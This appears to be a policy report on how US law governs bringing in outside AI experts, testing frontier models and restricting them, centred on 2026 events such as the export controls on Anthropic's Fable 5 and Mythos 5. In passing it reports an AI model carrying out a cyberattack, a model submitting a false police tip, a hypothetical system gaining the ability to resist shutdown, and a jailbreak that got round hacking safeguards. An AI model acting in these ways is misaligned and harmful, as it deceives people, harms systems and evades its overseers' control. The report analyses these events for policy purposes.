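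### One engineer and one week

Suppose an AI company releases a model that officials fear could help attackers break into electricity networks. On Monday an agency asks one of the company's engineers to help test the model by the following Monday. She is a US citizen with unvested stock options, which she cannot use yet, and she has never worked for the government.

| Rule | How it applies to her | Could she start within a week? |
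|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | The agency must approve a vacancy, advertise it and rank applicants | No |
| Personnel exchange | Her employer is a for-profit company | No |
| Expert appointment | The agency must show that its regular staff do not do this work | Unlikely |
| Schedule A, critical need | The agency can appoint her for 30 days | Possibly |
| Ban on outside pay | Special government employee status lets her keep her salary | Yes |
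| Conflict of interest | The test could affect her options and her employer | Only with a waiver |
| Security clearance | She needs one for classified work | Only with a very fast interim clearance, or on unclassified work |
| Pass, computer and accounts | These normally take a few weeks | Only if the agency hurries |

Selling her shares would not remove the conflict of interest. She cannot sell unvested options, and even if the company let her cash them in early, the law would still treat its interests as hers while she worked there. She would have to resign or get a waiver. If the model belonged to a rival, government lawyers would have to decide whether restricting that rival would directly benefit her employer, and she might also see the rival's secrets.

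Many of these steps can run at the same time, so the slowest one sets her start date. If her appointment takes two weeks, her computer and accounts three weeks, and her clearance six months, cutting the appointment to two days will not let her start sooner. Clearing her beforehand would let her start in three weeks instead of six months.

The agency might be able to avoid the appointment. Federal law generally forbids agencies to accept unpaid work, but makes an exception for emergencies involving the protection of life or property. The engineer could also stay in her job and answer officials' questions on her company's behalf. That requires no appointment, and officials would know whom she was working for.

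### Arrangements made in advance

The Institute for Law & AI's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. A programme office would recruit specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits, get them security clearances and train them together, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their usual jobs until the government called them up as special government employees, and would have job protections like those of military reservists.

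A first-time Top Secret clearance costs an agency at least $5,000, so clearing 500 reservists would cost at least $2.5 million, plus pay, training and staff. The America First Policy Institute has proposed a similar reserve at the Pentagon, with $100 million for pay and clearances.

Keeping a reserve ready through years without an emergency is harder. During the Cold War the government kept a National Defense Executive Reserve of volunteers, mostly from industry, to fill senior posts in a national emergency, but it never called them up. Congress's auditors reported in 1983 that the reserve had few members, little money and inconsistent training. No agency has a unit of the reserve today. An AI reserve would also draw its members from a few companies, which might need the same people during a crisis involving their own systems.

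Retainer contracts would be easier to arrange because Congress might not need to pass a law. An agency would clear a contractor's specialists in advance and pay only for the hours they worked. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters, and the CDC's agreements with commercial laboratories follow the same principle. Umbrella contracts usually take at least several months to set up, and orders under them can still take weeks. An agency would need staff who could judge the contractors' work, since contractors may advise officials but not make the government's decisions. Other transaction agreements are less suitable because they are meant mainly for research and prototypes, and the Commerce Department has no authority to sign them.

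Congress could create a hiring route specifically for AI emergencies. Such provisions are often only a sentence or two long, and this one could lift the limits on pay. The Office of Personnel Management could create a Schedule A category sooner, but it could not change pay set by law. A single route would save hiring staff from comparing several unsuitable existing ones, but it would not speed up clearances or resolve conflicts of interest. Congress could also let agencies across the government exchange staff with companies, as the Pentagon already can under a programme authorised in the 2017 defence bill.

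The administration has concentrated on longer appointments. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which places groups of 1,000 technical specialists in agencies for one or two years. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that government pay does not put everyone off, although these were not commitments. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in 2026 that he wanted experts to do "tours of duty" at the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). In August, OPM also set a goal that at least a third of outside hires should be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). These efforts could give agencies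 staff able to supervise outside experts, but they would not bring in an experienced specialist within a week.

### When the expert's employer is under scrutiny

Relaxing conflict-of-interest rules is riskiest when the government needs to investigate the expert's own employer. In the week of Kratsios's hearing, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to FedScoop. OpenAI's engineers probably knew the model best, but they also had a stake in how officials judged the company.

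The Institute for Law & AI accepts that conflict-of-interest rules are important but argues that emergencies reduce the risk they guard against. It expects outside experts to do mostly technical work, which offers less room for favouritism than making policy, and to leave before they gain much influence. Neither argument is fully reassuring. A technical test result could decide whether a company may keep selling its most valuable product, and a short appointment does not remove the temptation, since an engineer could influence that decision in an afternoon.

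People outside the government would have less reason to trust a finding that a model was safe if one of the developer's employees had helped make it. Suspicion about the UK's high-priority lane continued after the purchases were made, even though the UK inquiry found no evidence of corruption in the final decisions. Companies might also refuse to show their systems to government testers who were due to return to jobs at a rival.

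If officials excluded company engineers altogether, they would have to judge a system they did not understand. They could ask the developer's engineers to explain and repair the model, while people with no stake in the company ran the tests and officials decided what to do. Nonprofit groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could probably lend staff under the existing exchange rules. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND have more people who already hold clearances. But independent specialists are scarce, so an agency would need agreements with them before an emergency.

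## Rules that govern the assessment of a new AI capability

In February 2020, laboratories could not check a coronavirus test without samples held by others. A government team that has to judge a new AI model within days similarly needs access to the model, information from the developer, qualified staff, money and computers for testing, and permission to share its findings. Standing rules delay some of these, though officials can often use an exception. Others require powers that American law does not give the government, and a waiver cannot create them.

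### Access to the model

No federal statute requires a developer to let the government test a model before release, so access depends on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

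President Trump added another voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

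The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for the most capable ones. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

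Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer can offer less time or none. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The classified test measures only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon.

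*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

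Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

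Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will receive, but leaves less time to fix problems. It could also miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a developer uses a new system for its own AI research, and the system gains the ability to resist shutdown. The company never releases it, so a review tied to release would not begin.

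The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials can still test these models without permission after release, but they lose the chance to learn of dangers beforehand. That matters because a developer cannot take back an open model once people have copied it.

Critics object most to the secrecy of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

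Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the best reason for some secrecy, which is that detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers measure and improve their own systems. That reason applies to the test questions, but it does not explain why smaller developers cannot read how to submit a model, how long a review takes or how officials protect what they receive.

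The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Regulators often combine those jobs, as the FDA does for medical tests, but the FDA publishes what it expects and applicants can dispute its interpretation. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. It admits that an extra assessor would take time, but thinks the delay would be manageable because several centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities.

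### Questions for companies

A team may also need to ask how a developer trained a model, or whether anyone has used it in an attack. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 limits how agencies ask. Its implementing regulation, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (eCFR, 1995), applies when an agency asks ten or more people or organizations identical questions within 12 months, even if answering is voluntary.

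The agency must first publish its questions and give the public 60 days to comment. It then sends them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. OMB must allow at least 30 more days for comment and has up to 60 days to decide. The process therefore takes at least 90 days, not counting the time to write the questions.

Whether the Act would slow an AI assessment depends on whom the agency asks. The examples below apply the regulation's definitions and exemptions.

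| What officials want to do | Does the Act require clearance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one developer about its new model | No | The request goes to a single respondent |
| Send the six largest developers the same questionnaire | Probably | The regulation presumes that questions to most of an industry reach ten or more |
| Ask each of the six different questions | Probably not | The questions are not identical |
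| Ask 40 electricity companies the same questions about attacks | Yes | More than ten respondents |
| Investigate one named company after opening a case file | No | Exempt as an investigation of a specific party |
| Gather information as an intelligence activity | No | Exempt |
| Run tests on the model | No | Officials observe the results directly |

The Act would therefore rarely stop officials from questioning the developer of a worrying model. It would do more to slow a survey of the model's possible victims, because officials would want comparable answers from many of them.

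Under an emergency procedure, an agency head can ask OMB to act before the usual periods end if the information is essential to the agency's mission and normal clearance would probably harm the public, if something unanticipated has happened, or if normal clearance would probably disrupt the collection (eCFR's *Emergency processing*). The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, asked to start a collection seven days after publishing its notice and to continue for 180 days (*Agency Request for Emergency Processing of Collection of Information*).

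Agencies may interpret the procedure more narrowly than the regulation requires. Under guidance from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), it is only for unforeseeable circumstances in which normal clearance would cause significant harm, and failure to plan is no excuse. That could be a problem for AI, since experts have predicted many of the advances that might cause an emergency. European buyers faced the same difficulty in 2020 because their urgency exception required an unforeseeable event. An agency could avoid this problem by getting a standard questionnaire approved in advance, since an ordinary approval can last three years.

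In 2016, Congress also gave the HHS Secretary the power to waive the Paperwork Reduction Act for voluntary questions during a public health emergency, but no official has a matching power for AI in general. The Niskanen Center's *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues for redesigning the whole Act, which it describes as having considerable strengths but serious flaws, especially in the process for public input.

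The Paperwork Reduction Act governs how officials request information but does not require anyone to provide it. The main power to compel answers is in the Defense Production Act. Title VII of that Act lets the president order assessments of the country's industrial base (The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*). Officials can require reports and inspect a company's records, premises and property. It is unclear whether inspecting property would include running tests on an AI model.

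President Biden relied on this power in October 2023, when he ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results and how they protected the models. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the reporting requirement a permanent regulation. Another president could issue a similar order in a day. An agency would still need clearance to ask ten or more companies the same questions, and companies might argue in court that routine reports on AI do not serve national defence.

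The power can also lapse, because the section on gathering information is not one of the few that never expire. Congress let most of the Act lapse for ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On 22 October 2026 Trump invoked the Act to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), so his administration evidently considered it still in force.

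### CAISI's staff, money and computers

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is the obvious choice to assess a new AI capability. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It is part of NIST, and no statute establishes it or defines its job, so an administration can reorganize it at will. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that neither the rest of government nor the developers have any legal duty to listen to it.

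It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. These changes would matter in an emergency even if every tester stayed, because somebody has to assign staff to a test and take the findings to people who can act.

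CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That counts $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. The think tank estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, including testing models for hacking and biological weapons capabilities and for hidden backdoors. It based the estimate on assumed staffing levels and salaries, which it checked against testing organizations such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

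The institute sets computing at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million of that $84 million budget. The same share of $15 million would be about $1 million.

Federal officials generally cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, and Congress was slow to provide more. The president asked for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but a stopgap law held agencies at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the centre probably began the new fiscal year with less than before. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill, would give CAISI a basis in statute. Some lawmakers wanted it to authorize far more money for the centre, but a House procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million.

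The Commerce Department has ways around these limits. Other agencies can pay CAISI for evaluations, and the department has a fund for one-time expenses. It could also move money within NIST's laboratory account of about $1.1 billion. The Institute for Progress considers about 70 percent of that account flexible, and the gap between $15 million and $84 million is about 9 percent of the flexible part. Moving that much would hurt other laboratories, but because the department could do it, the centre's size reflects officials' priorities as well as the law.

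Federal rules also require an official to approve the security of an information system before an agency uses it. For cloud services, agencies often rely on FedRAMP, a shared review. Approval commonly takes months, though the rules set no minimum time. The official can also accept the remaining risk and approve a system for a limited time or purpose. Testers can sometimes avoid the delay by using the developer's computers, if they trust the developer not to watch or change the test.

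It is hard to tell how much such approvals delayed officials in 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids and other essential systems, still lacked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress. Security approval could have been the cause, but so could Anthropic's choice of users or poor coordination between agencies. Hiring and clearance rules would slow any attempt to bring in more testers.

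### Permission to share the findings

Testers who find something dangerous need to tell officials who can act, companies that can fix it and sometimes the public. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The developer can consent to disclosure, so the usual solution is to agree in advance on what testers may publish. A company may be less willing to agree afterwards if its model has just failed a test.

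Classification is a separate obstacle, because the June order makes the cyber test itself classified. An engineer without a clearance might learn that her model crossed the threshold but not how. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The 2009 general order on classified information also lets the head of an agency authorize disclosure to people without clearances in an emergency, when there is an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the country. That exception could let officials warn a power company within an hour if they thought to use it.

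In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though no classification rule required this. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Those models were already public, so publishing such findings revealed no American company's secrets. The administration could still reasonably fear that a detailed report would show attackers which weaknesses to use.

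In October the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

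*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing. Critics feared officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. The arrangement may shorten the time between a test result and a decision, but outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

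### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful comparison because it also has no regulatory powers. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The funding ratios differ because Transformer included the loan and the Associated Press did not.

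When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the companies' safety documents listed several weaknesses found by AISI, the British institute, and none found by CAISI. This suggests that AISI tests more effectively, though CAISI could have reported problems privately. AISI also has closer ties to decision makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the national cyber security agency.

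The British case shows that a government can get access to leading models without a law if developers want its help. Companies may cooperate partly because AISI is good at finding problems they would rather fix before release. That incentive is weakest when the government is most worried, because a company that expects an unfavourable finding has the most reason to refuse. AISI's access does not settle the question for the United States, which would need to act on a finding against an American company.

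### Incident reports and emergency plans

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, and a similar Illinois law will take effect. These reports go to state officials, so federal testers receive them only if a state passes them on.

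In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm and would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. Even for a serious incident, California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers it, so such a deadline cannot shorten the time before anyone notices. It also does not apply to a dangerous ability that has not yet caused an incident.

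The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that reporting is not the same as responding, and that no federal plan sets out what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. Wasil and colleagues had recommended such plans in 2024, with triggers to activate them and regular drills. They also proposed a hotline with trained staff, inspectors based inside AI companies, regular interviews with company employees and a dedicated emergency unit.

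Several of these proposals would need little new law. Company employees who answer officials as part of their jobs do not count as separate people under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so an agency could interview 30 of them at one developer without clearance. Placing inspectors at companies would be harder, because a company could refuse to admit them. Wasil and colleagues modelled their proposed inspectors on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who work under a licensing law that has no counterpart in AI.

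In 2026, in the days after the release of Claude Mythos, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, according to the Institute for Progress. An advance plan would have settled who should join the task force and which agencies needed the model.

### Rules and missing powers

Nobody has shown that the Paperwork Reduction Act or security approval delayed an AI assessment in 2026. The best-documented problems arose because developers could refuse access and the administration chose to stop CAISI's publications. But a slow rule can discourage people without leaving a record. Officials who expect clearance to take 90 days may never draft a questionnaire, just as some laboratories may never have started developing a coronavirus test because they expected to need an EUA.

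The two kinds of delay need different remedies. Officials can prepare for a rule by clearing questions, systems and staff beforehand. Only Congress can create a lasting power to test a model whose developer refuses. It could do so without requiring government permission for release, and so avoid repeating the FDA's authorization requirement.

| Limit on an assessment | Kind of limit | Ordinary time | Exception | Has anyone tried it? |
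|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | No legal power | Up to 30 days of testing, if the developer agrees | None, because there is no rule to waive | Developers gave access voluntarily in 2026 |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | Rule | At least 90 days | Emergency processing, for up to six months | Yes, for other subjects; no known AI emergency |
| Compulsory questions under the Defense Production Act | Power that expires | No fixed time | Congress must renew the power | Yes, for AI developers under the 2023 order |
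| Hiring and security clearance | Rule | Months | Short appointments and interim clearances | Yes, though rarely within days |
| Security approval of software | Rule | Commonly months | Approval for a limited time or purpose | No known case in an AI emergency |
| Appropriations | Rule | Until Congress passes a new budget | Transfers, loans and purchases by other agencies | Yes, the loan to CAISI |
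| Trade secrets | Rule | None if the developer consents | Disclosure under legal authority | No known case in an AI emergency |
| Classification | Rule | Until an official declassifies | Emergency disclosure by an agency head | No known case in an AI emergency |
| Halt to CAISI's publications | Official decision | Since June 2026 | Officials can reverse it at any time | Not by early November 2026 |

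## Rules that govern restricting an AI system

Officials need legal authority to restrict an AI model that testers find too dangerous to leave in use, but no American statute gives an agency a general power to withdraw a model from the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead, a day after the government received a warning. Anthropic responded by switching off two models for every user in the world.

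### How an agency makes a binding rule

A federal agency normally makes rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposal, invites public comment, answers the significant comments and publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments, and the White House can take up to 90 days to review an important rule. Opponents can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a step or gave poor reasons. The FDA's rule on laboratory-made tests took seven months to go from proposal to final rule, and a court then struck it down.

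An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must publish its reasons, and courts read the exception narrowly. In November 2021 HHS used it to require COVID-19 vaccination for staff at health facilities that take federal insurance money. Opponents argued that HHS could have asked for comments during the two months it spent writing the rule. In January 2022 the Supreme Court accepted that the need to get staff vaccinated before the winter was good cause. The exception gives an agency no new powers, so an agency that wanted to use it against an AI model would still need a statute that covers AI models.

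Congress exempted export controls from most of these procedures. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department does not have to invite public comment on them, and the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review do not apply. People can still ask a court to decide whether the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. Commerce can also privately impose a control on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

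The president can also act quickly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, by declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred presidents from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", and a company could argue that the term covers a model's answers.

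| Route | When it can take effect | Main limit for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Months after the proposal | Needs a statute that covers AI models |
| Rule issued for good cause | On publication | Needs the same statute, and a court can reject the claim of urgency |
| Export-control letter | On delivery | Must concern an export or a release to a foreigner |
| Emergency economic powers | After the president declares an emergency | Needs a foreign threat, and exempts information |
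| Voluntary request | When the company agrees | The company can refuse |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test the safeguards before launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

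Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Officials spent much of Friday on the phone to Anthropic. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff but not permanent residents of the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to R Street, a Washington think tank.

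Many reports say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) attributes this to a person close to the company, who also said that officials raised no detailed concerns beforehand. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a similar source, who said the 90 minutes came with an earlier phone request to take Fable down. The deadline may therefore have applied to that request and not to the letter.

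Officials describe the day differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official called the controls "a last resort" in a Politico interview quoted by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Anthropic's side told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether officials had trouble reaching Amodei.

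In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 blocked. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

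### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to open the model's full hacking abilities to Fable's users. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbroken model found a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

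That is the right comparison to make, because a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the government released no assessment that outsiders could compare with it. However, the comparison covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic expects somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. On the Friday afternoon, an official with an incomplete report could reasonably have feared that the reported technique was the first sign of one.

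Anthropic spent part of the 18 days training a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

CAISI seems to have had little say. Its staff apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly either briefed officials on what it could do or was briefed himself. Transformer concludes that the evaluations barely affected the outcome. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, gave a different impression at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

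Both accounts could be true if CAISI tested the model and other people decided what to do. But according to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the original safeguards as well as the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view fairly, the government's best testers thought the original safeguards were strong, even though the order had been justified by their weakness.

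Officials may also have acted out of concern about Chinese access. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the government suspected a China-linked organization of having used the model. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Concern about Chinese access would explain the choice of export controls better than concern about jailbreaks does.

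### Is using a model an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

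American law treats some releases of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exports to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the source code of a controlled program, for example, counts as an export. The rule fits a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fairly well, since anyone who has them can run the model. But Fable's users never received the weights; they sent questions to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely like this was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked it.

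Commerce could reply that access may leak some of the technology, because a foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a process called distillation. A Harvard Law Review contributor doubts this argument because export rules already exempt a program's machine-readable code, even though engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer it. Rozenshtein suggests a better reply: an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack could be controlled "technology". That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all use by foreigners would also need proof that Anthropic's filters did not work.

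A company with staff in Canada that used Fable 5 sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which made it less likely that a judge would decide the question.

### A rule about nationality

Officials warned that somebody might use the model to attack computer systems. The rule they used was based on where a user was born or held a passport, which was a poor fit for that danger.

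| User | Did the order bar them? | Would barring them reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| An American criminal | No | Yes |
| A British hospital | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's foreign safety researchers | Yes | No, and it could delay a repair |
| A foreign hacker posing as an American | Yes, but Anthropic could not spot them | Yes |
| A foreign intelligence service | Yes | Yes |

The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic could not obey it without shutting out everyone, including ordinary customers. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI.

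The FDA had the opposite problem in February 2020. Its authorization requirement was aimed at the right problem, inaccurate tests, but the agency took 25 days to relax it. Commerce needed one day because Secretary Lutnick could act by letter, without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce was also less open than HHS had been in 2020. The HHS Secretary's declaration for tests was public and applied to every developer, whereas outsiders learned the wording of Lutnick's letter only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

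### Claims of a political motive

Anthropic had been quarrelling with the administration for months. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is contesting in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

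Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. One official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently for a technical reason, because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Anthropic had also spent months warning people how dangerous Mythos could be, which gave officials reason to take the risk seriously even without a grudge. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to help get the models back online, which suggests that any wish to hurt the company didn't last long.

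The evidence does not settle the matter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining what the threat is, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models have the same weakness. Without published criteria, even an order given for good reasons can look like favouritism.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

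Two White House offices soon asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. It described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach.

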